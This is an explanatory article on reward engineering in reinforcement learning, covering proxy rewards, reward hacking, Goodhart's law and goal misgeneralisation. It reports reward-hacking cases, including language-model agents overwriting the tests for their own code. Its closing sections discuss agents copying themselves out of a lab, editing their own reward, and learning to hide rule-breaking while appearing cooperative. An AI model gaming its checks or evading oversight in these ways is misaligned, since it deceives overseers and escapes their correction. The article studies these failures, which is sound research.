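# Reward engineering: how reward functions for autonomous systems are specified, structured and checked

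## What a reward function is and why it is hard to write

Reward engineering is the design of reward functions for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, gets a number after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots, simulated cars and language models.

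Usage of the term "reward engineering" varies a little. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) applies it both to writing a reward function from scratch and to having another algorithm design one. It uses "reward shaping" for the narrower practice of adding supplementary rewards to make a task easier to learn.

### A car that learns from numbers

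In a driving simulator, an agent has to get a car from A to B. Many times a second, the agent reads the *state*, which here consists of the car's position in its lane, its speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. It then picks an *action*, some combination of steering, accelerating and braking. The simulator moves forward one step to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to that step, say +1 for staying in the lane and −100 for a collision. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. An untrained policy is close to random, and training adjusts it.

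Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, and usually gives later rewards less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the car earns 100 points on arrival, fifty steps from now. With γ = 0.99, that arrival adds about 60 points to the current return, and with γ = 0.9 it adds about half a point. So the same reward function can make arrival matter a lot or very little, depending on γ. The states, actions, rules of movement, reward function and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

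To choose well the agent needs an estimate of where each action leads. The *value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, improves these estimates after every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

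The update moves the old estimate for the action just tried a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards a fresh estimate. The fresh estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next value is 8, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and the new value is 5 + 0.1 × (8.2 − 5) = 5.32.

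Over many thousands of repetitions, this update carries consequences back to the values of earlier actions. After enough crashes, every action open to a car entering a bend too fast has a low value, and the update then lowers the value of failing to brake one step earlier, so nobody has to write a rule about braking before bends. But the task enters the formula only through $r_t$. If the designer also cares about passengers' comfort and $r_t$ does not depend on it, nothing else in the update will account for it.

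### The objective and the rule that stands in for it

The intended objective for the car is something like "get there safely, legally, smoothly and without dawdling". The reward function is a few lines of code over quantities a simulator or sensor can measure. In games the two are nearly the same, because the game comes with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that work such as answering emails or running a business has no such score. Driving doesn't come with a score either. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, observes that driving has no perfect definition, so designers fall back on what they can measure, such as the absence of accidents.

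A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for the intended objective. It is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from that objective. Reward hacking occurs when an agent collects a high reward while failing the objective.

The reward hypothesis is the claim that a sum of single numbers can express anything we would call a goal or purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which requirements a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold. Most engineering projects run into trouble well before this question matters, because the designer did not think of some situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who checks that the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind. The agent later meets new terrain, where maximising the same reward leads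 to a bad outcome. The paper proposes that the agent treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the scenarios the designer considered.

The designer's own problem also has a formal statement. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, extend a 2009 formulation by Singh, Lewis and Barto and write it as

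$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R} \; S\big(L(E,R),\, I\big)$$

Here E is the environment, R is a candidate reward function, and L is the learning algorithm, which takes E and R and returns a policy. I is the instruction that describes the intended behaviour, and S scores how well the policy's behaviour matches it. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest-scoring policy.

An agent's behavior depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward function. A reward function that captures the objective exactly can still be a poor choice if the algorithm cannot learn from it, and a function that works with one algorithm may fail with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent must stay fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. They generated 5,196 reward functions, trained agents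 on them, and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones.

The score S is the other source of error. The formula treats it as given, but in practice it comes from a person watching videos or an automatic check that covers part of the objective. Lee and colleagues describe a humanoid robot instructed to push a package gently to a target. Under some reward functions, the robot learned to kick or throw the package, and the benchmark's automatic check counted this as success because the task goal was reached.

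### Sparse and dense rewards

The most faithful reward function is often the simplest, which gives 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is *sparse*. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines a reward as sparse when a very small but nonzero share of the state transitions allowed by the environment earn more than the baseline reward, which is usually zero. A *dense* reward gives informative feedback at every step. For a task with a goal state, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a sparse reward of 1 when the current state accomplishes the goal and a dense reward equal to minus the distance between the current state and the goal.

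Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained agent seldom earns one. A car that steers at random will not reach B, so every attempt returns zero and the Q-learning update has no basis for preferring one attempt to another. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* compares this to a course whose only graded assignment is the final exam. *MOVEMO*, a paper by Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues on building reward functions from state machines, similarly says that a car rewarded only on travel time might need an almost infinite number of trials before it drives properly.

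Recent experiments support this and show that the model's success rate before training also matters. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, a thousand training steps raised success to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, success went from 2.4% to 2.5%. In the robot experiments by Lee and colleagues, the sparse reward led to an average success rate of 0.17 across twelve tabletop tasks, compared with 0.74 for the dense rewards that the benchmark's human designers wrote.

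Why does sparsity slow learning so badly? There are two candidate explanations, that few actions pay or that payment comes late, and Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate them in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent chooses a sequence of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. If d is the initial distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, and β grows as the target gets smaller, then for large distances the training time grows roughly as

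$$t_* \propto \frac{e^{\beta d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

By the fuller formula, starting about 4.5 target radii away instead of 3.2 makes training take roughly fifty times as long. Training time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of time steps before the reward did not affect this slowdown. Delaying the reward only meant that the agent first learned to reach the target and later straightened its path.

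The model's assumptions make delayed rewards easier to learn from. The target moves independently of what the agent does, and each time step has its own parameters, which Vastola and Rajan call unrealistic. In a real car, one early steering error changes every state that follows. Still, the result fits the argument in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that sparse rewards alone do not reliably indicate a difficult task. Learning is hardest when the untrained agent almost never succeeds by chance.

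Designers therefore move to dense rewards, which they mostly find by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used this method to design their most recent reward function. But a dense reward contains a judgement about every intermediate step, and any of those judgements can be wrong. For example, if the reward is minus the straight-line distance to B and the only bridge lies in the opposite direction, the reward falls as the agent moves towards the bridge.

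Rewards that are sensible individually can also combine to favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the car gets +1 for each step in its lane and +50 for arriving, which matters more, and an episode ends on arrival or after 200 steps. Without discounting, a car that stays in its lane and arrives after 100 steps collects 150 points, while a car that sits parked in its lane for the whole episode collects 200.

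Experts make this kind of mistake. Booth and colleagues asked 30 of them to train the best agent they could in the hunger-and-thirst grid world, where the reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the policy that maximised the reward function departed significantly from what the expert intended. The experts tended to rate how good each state and action was relative to the others, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. A reward function for a real car would have many more numbers to set than this toy world does.

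Training can use both kinds of reward in turn. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) describes training an agent to find short quantum circuits, a task where an untrained model has no chance of solving an episode and so would always receive the same success reward. The developers first trained it on a dense reward that measured how far the circuit still was from the goal. Because an agent that always takes the largest immediate improvement may end up no better than existing greedy methods, they added a second phase with the plain success reward. The combination outperformed the dense reward alone. The order makes sense because a success reward becomes informative once success is no longer rare.

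### Dewey's principle and Christiano's problem

Daniel Dewey named this difficulty in a 2014 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*. In Mallozzi and colleagues' restatement of the principle, designing rewards that elicit the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous. It becomes more important because fewer people are on hand to step in, and more difficult because a more general agent meets more kinds of situation and the reward function has to rank behaviours correctly in all of them.

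The evidence for this trend is suggestive at best. Lee and colleagues found that human-written dense rewards reached 0.74 success on the tabletop tasks but only 0.08 on four tasks in which a humanoid robot has to use its whole body. This drop is in the direction Dewey's principle predicts. But the humanoid tasks are harder to learn under any reward (their own system reached only 0.42), so reward design cannot explain the whole drop.

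Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later used Dewey's phrase for a more specific problem. In his version, the task is open-ended and has no simple goal that anyone could write down. An overseer who is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions can examine a record of what the agent did and give the agent a reward between 0 and 1. The problem is how the overseer should evaluate the agent so that the agent's highest-scoring strategy is also to make good decisions.

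An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still misjudge its actions. In Christiano's example, the agent's task is to draw an original picture, and it copies an existing one with some changes. The agent has to look at only one picture to make the copy, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to catch it. The agent knows more about this action than the overseer does because the agent's own computation produced it. Christiano suggests letting the overseer see how the agent arrived at the action, which is simple if the agent visibly looked at a picture and hard if it memorised the picture during training. Dewey's worry was that the designer cannot foresee every situation, whereas Christiano's overseer can miss what matters even though it is present in every situation.

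### Learned rewards and written ones

A designer can also have an algorithm learn the reward function from people instead of writing it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates the task and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. In preference-based learning, people compare two stretches of behaviour and a model learns to give the preferred one a higher total reward. Yu and colleagues note that demonstrating or comparing is much easier than turning a vague aim into a formula, but they also call the inverse problem ill-posed, since many different reward functions explain the same expert behaviour. For example, a driver who always keeps to the right may care about the rules of the road or may want the next exit. Lee and colleagues add that learned reward models need curated data, take a lot of computation to run inside simulators that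 execute thousands of copies in parallel, and are hard to correct once they go wrong. Reward code takes little computation to run, and a designer can read it and change a faulty line.

Other programs can also analyse a written rule if it has enough structure. One way to give it structure is to write it as a *state machine*, or automaton, which is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them when events occur. A state machine for the car might have the states "driving", "waiting at a red light" and "arrived", and the event "light turns green" would move it from "waiting at a red light" to "driving". Each state is a coarse label, much simpler than the full list of positions and speeds that the agent reads.

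Requirements about sequences need *temporal logic*, a formal language whose basic operators include "always" and "eventually". "Always, the car is on the road" holds if the car is on the road at every step. "Eventually, the car arrives" holds if the car has arrived at some step. A single step off the road refutes the first statement. Without a deadline, no finite drive can refute the second, because the car could still arrive later.

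The same operators can describe the reward function itself. Mallozzi and colleagues write AG for "in every state of every possible run", and one of their examples is AG(x > 20 ⇒ reward < 0). If x is a car's speed, the formula requires the reward to be negative whenever the speed exceeds 20. A car that exceeds 20 at every step still satisfies the formula if each of those steps earns a negative reward.

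## How a misspecified reward leads to unintended behaviour

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

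DeepMind (2020) says the targets in CoastRunners gave the agent extra reward on the way to the real goal, which changed the best policy from racing to circling. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue more generally in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. In CoastRunners, hitting targets was at most a sign of a good race, but the agent earned the points whether or not it was racing.

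### A loop worth more than the finish

A made-up version of the game shows how the numbers work. Suppose finishing takes 50 steps, pays 100 and ends the episode. A loop takes 5 steps and pays 4 at the end of each lap, and the boat can circle for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{finish}} = 100 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 60.5$$

$$G_{\text{loop}} = 4\,(0.99^{5} + 0.99^{10} + \dots) = \frac{4 \times 0.99^{5}}{1 - 0.99^{5}} \approx 77.6$$

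So the agent does better by circling, even though the reward for one lap is a twenty-fifth of the prize. Finishing is better only if the prize exceeds 77.6 / 0.605, or about 128.

A prize of 150 would make racing the boat's best policy here, but the threshold of 128 holds only for this discount factor. At 0.9 the prize has to exceed about 1,119, because a finish fifty steps away then counts for very little. At 0.999 it has to exceed about 839, because the endless loop keeps almost all of its value. Even when the prize is large enough to make racing the best policy, an agent that starts hitting targets long before it first crosses the finish line may still settle into the loop.

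### How a reward comes apart from the objective

The simplest fault is a missing term. If a car's reward depends only on arrival time, the reward gives it no incentive to avoid soaking pedestrians. Researchers call damage to something the reward leaves out a *side effect*. Optimisation makes side effects worse than neglect alone would, because the agent will give up any amount of an unrewarded good for a little more of a rewarded one. The *true reward* is a reward function that expresses the intended objective exactly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy with only some of the features that matter can push the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that extra amounts of a feature matter less the more of it there already is, and that gaining more of one feature requires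 giving up more and more of the others.

A reward function can also include every relevant term but give one the wrong weight. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained simulated cars on a reward that penalised lane changes too lightly. The resulting policies scored poorly on the reward with the intended penalty.

An agent can also satisfy the measurement without achieving the goal. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt could earn that reward by cleaning the floor or by covering the lens. Something like this has happened in real training. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled the learned reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a simulated garden in which a robot should water tomatoes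 but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. Language-model agents do the same kind of thing when they overwrite the tests for their own code.

Finally, the reward signal itself can be corrupt. In an example from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a household robot learns to stay in the shower, because water shorts out the sensor that measures its reward and the reading jumps to the maximum. They model this with a corruption function C, which turns the true reward of a state s into the reward the agent observes:

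$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1. Elsewhere it may leave the reward unchanged.

Without further assumptions, no agent can learn to overcome a corrupted reward signal. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with a mirror world, in which every state's true reward is 1 minus its value in the original and the corruption differs so that the agent's observations are the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it acts identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. An agent's *regret* is the shortfall from what a fully informed agent would have earned, and every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

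Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In some environments, both suffer close to the highest possible regret, even though the observed reward is corrupt in only a few states and the agent can move about freely. This is a problem for any plan in which the agent interprets its reward instead of maximising it, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design. Such an agent still needs another source of information to interpret the reward.

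Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. The robot could learn in the hallway, where its sensors work, that standing in the shower achieves nothing. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent can observe a given state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote identifies the true reward. This works for sensor faults that depend on where the agent takes the reading, but not for a human supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere.

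The boundaries between these faults are blurry. Everitt and colleagues count the CoastRunners boat as a case of corrupt reward, and Skalse and colleagues call the usual distinction between tampering with a reward and gaming it somewhat imprecise. The distinctions still help engineers because different faults need different repairs; for example, adding a reward term for water on the floor will not fix a short-circuited sensor.

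### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, and gave the question a strict form. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two functions are *hackable*, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

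If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The pair of reward functions is *unhackable* if no switch between two policies in the set has this effect.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The proxy and the true reward are then an unhackable pair, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the two rooms at 2 and the attic at 1. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on their size. Giving 1 per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen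 are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

These safe cases depend on the robot always making the same choice. Suppose the robot instead tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. With the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, this policy averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 in true value. A policy of always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value. The pair is now hackable because the proxy ranks the coin-tossing policy higher even though its true value is lower.

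Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including ones that randomise, only two kinds of pair are unhackable. Either the two reward functions rank every policy identically, or at least one of them gives every policy the same return and so says nothing about what to do. The proof rests on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of visits:

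$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here F counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which return increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, some step through the space raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Where policies fill a continuous region, such a step always leads to another policy.

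Ignoring bad policies doesn't avoid the result, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best one still fill a region. A finite set of policies leaves gaps, and Skalse and colleagues found that informative unhackable proxies exist for such sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this, requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a second reward function can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally. The first is equivalent to the true reward, the second is hackable and the third is uninformative.

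A guarantee is easier to obtain for a smaller set of policies, but it is also less valuable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one of its results for a set of two policies, the trained policy and a reference policy. The result rules out a harmful switch between those two but does not cover any other policy that training might produce.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value, but the definition gives such a policy the same weight as the reverse. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking in practice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies but does not establish how often they fail.

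### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Exam results, for instance, track what students know until the students have enough reason to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that as training pushes the proxy reward up, the true reward rises at first and later falls.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used thousands of small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 cells and random worlds of up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing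 pressure, from a random policy up to the best policy for that proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in all. Real proxies aren't designed by blending random reward functions, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real projects fail, but it shows that the effect can occur in environments that weren't built to produce it.

The explanation uses the same space of visit counts, where the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts somewhere inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and slides along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again and may also cause a decline. Good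 results early in training are therefore weak evidence about what more training will do.

This picture suggests a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. Training should stop at the first policy i for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the policy's visit counts, η. On the right side, ‖R₁‖ is the size of the part of the proxy that the choice of policy can affect. While the left side is larger than the right, the return under every true reward within the angle θ also rises. Once it is smaller, the return under at least one of these rewards would fall.

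In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the decline every time, but it stopped training so early that it lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets θ too small, and finding a good value requires some way of judging the true reward. The rule makes sense where a decline would be very harmful and a mediocre policy is acceptable.

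### What more capable agents did with flawed proxies

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested whether better agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they also chose a reward function to serve as the true one. They trained agents on the proxies, varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task, and recorded both the proxy and true rewards.

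| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Behaviour shifted suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost missing | Yes | Yes |
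| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is the proxy that replaces commute time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto a motorway by slightly slowing the traffic already there. Larger networks learned to stop the merging cars altogether. This raised average speed because the many cars on the motorway kept moving, but the cars on the slip road remained stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of it.

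Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. Agents with finer control over acceleration did worse on it in the traffic task, and more complete infection data slightly lowered it in the COVID task. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table shows no fall for that proxy, but it records the effect of network size, not training time.

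However, with four of the nine proxies, true reward did not fall as networks grew. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, so the flaw did no harm. The experiments are small by present standards. For the speed proxy, the trusted policy that Pan and colleagues used as a baseline had a single hidden layer of four units. The study shows that greater capability can turn a tolerable proxy into a bad one, but it does not measure how often this happens in today's systems. Improving the reward can reduce the harm. Karwowski and colleagues report a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which language models also followed a Goodhart curve, and the decline was gentler when the learned reward model was larger or had more training data.

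Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically, by measuring how much a new policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

### Proxies that hold only for familiar behaviour

These failures can occur even when the proxy is closely related to the objective. Pan and colleagues found that in most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, even for policies that exploited the proxy.

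Laidlaw and colleagues base a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the objective for some familiar range of behaviour, which they represent by a *base policy*, such as a standard model of human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a good sign of short commutes while people drive normally, but people hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the correlation need not hold when a car does so.

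This definition avoids two awkward verdicts. A reward function that is simply the negative of the true one doesn't count as hacked, because it was never a reasonable proxy. Nor does a policy that improves on normal behaviour but falls short of the best possible. The definition also yields a bound on the damage. If r is the correlation and σ the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, then

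$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each ΔJ is the trained policy's gain over the base policy. χ² measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state and action. It is zero if they match and grows quickly when the trained policy often visits states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. The bound doesn't apply if the trained policy visits any that the base policy never does. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² = 4 instead, the right side is −0.25, so the bound no longer guarantees improvement.

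Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty for this difference. Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a related penalty on changes in the probability of each action, but it can miss small changes that add up over time. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy on each action, yet the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

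In the traffic task, the true reward (in thousands) was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 after training on the proxy alone, −1.15 after training with the new penalty, and −0.93 after training on the true reward. The penalty helped much less in the COVID task, where it gave −11.17, compared with −12.26 for the base policy and −2.65 for training on the true reward. In each case, Laidlaw and colleagues report the result for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which would be harder to identify for a designer without access to the true reward.

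In their insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated cost to the patient as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed this, taking health as the true reward and using a proxy that puts weight on saving money. In both studies, the "true" reward is the objective the experimenters chose.

Definitions of reward hacking still vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as the proxy far exceeding the true reward for some state and action, which would include an error in a state that no agent ever reaches. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, instead requires that optimisation shift a model towards outputs with high proxy reward and lower true quality. A claim that a method "prevents reward hacking" can therefore mean quite different things depending on the definition used.

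### Whether the agent wants the reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that an agent trained with reward wants reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, if developers trained a reward optimizer by rewarding it for eating pizza, it would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway. Turner does not expect training to produce such an agent by default. In his account, reward during training strengthens whatever computation the network performed just before receiving it. The resulting agent may like pizza and have no attitude to reward.

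A misspecified reward leads the boat to circle whether it values points or has only learned a habit of turning left, because the updates strengthened circling in either case. The disagreement matters for ways of earning reward that the agent has not yet tried. A robot that has never stood in the shower has received no reward for doing so, and on Turner's account it has no particular reason to go there. A robot that searches through possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward might go as soon as it works out how the water would affect the sensor. Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly from experience and do no such planning.

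The Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises a related essay by Turner in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). Turner thinks it is needlessly difficult to write a training objective that captures almost exactly what people want and then get the AI to care about that objective and nothing else. This strategy is common, but in Turner's view a training signal can produce good behaviour without being a perfect statement of what is good.

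Not all the evidence since then supports him. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear in AI systems. It adds that focusing only on AIs that care about reward would miss related motivations that are at least about as plausible. These motivations are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because an agent that wants the reward and one that wants the task done will act alike as long as doing the task is the best way to get the reward.

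### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end. It had learned something like "get to the end of the level", which had earned the same rewards during training as "get to the coin". Changing the reward function would not have helped, because it was already correct, but training the agent on levels with the coin in different places might have.

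Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes one way this can happen in *Reward Function Design* (2025). Many agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of value, because the reward arrives only after they act. Training moves the estimate towards the reward function, but the two can differ for a plan unlike any the agent has tried. Normally the agent carries out the plan, receives the actual reward and corrects the estimate. If the plan is for the agent to copy itself out of the laboratory or edit its own reward function, the correction would come too late.

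Byrnes illustrates such a gap with human behaviour. Taking an addictive drug would be highly rewarding to the brain's learning system, but many people avoid it because they do not want to become addicts. Some alcoholics even take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but someone who wrote the reward function and expected the agent to follow it would see a loss of control.

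Designers face a trade-off between reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. The more closely an agent's motivations fit the reward function, the more thoroughly it exploits the function's errors. If training stops before the fit is close, the agent's goals depend more on what it happened to encounter first. Byrnes thinks the simplest form of early stopping, which ends all updates to the agent's desires after a set time, is too crude to solve this problem.

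### Rewards that depend only on outward behaviour

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to what the reward function should be and the rest to how to maximise it. A tiny change to the function can produce an agent that behaves entirely differently. If a board-game program gets +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same training code will make it extremely good at losing.

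Byrnes's main example of why reward functions are hard to design is a penalty for lying. A programmer can write "negative reward for lying", but the penalty will apply only when something detects the lie, so in effect it is "negative reward for getting caught lying". Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, and he thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that acts cooperatively while looking for chances to do serious harm.

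Byrnes argues that during training an agent will sometimes break a rule in a minor or deniable way, go unnoticed and achieve its goal. The training update then strengthens whatever led to this outcome. Over many repetitions, the agent learns that breaking rules undetected is generally good, and it applies the lesson to larger matters as its abilities grow. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to deal with flagrant lying and cheating, since developers can see and penalise them, but he is concerned about what remains afterwards.

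Byrnes wants researchers to study people as a partial counterexample. Most people don't learn to betray absent friends, though they could often get away with it. He explains this by supposing that the human reward system responds to thoughts as well as events, so that just thinking of a friend's suffering is unpleasant. An AI reward function that worked this way would need the agent's internal computation as an input.

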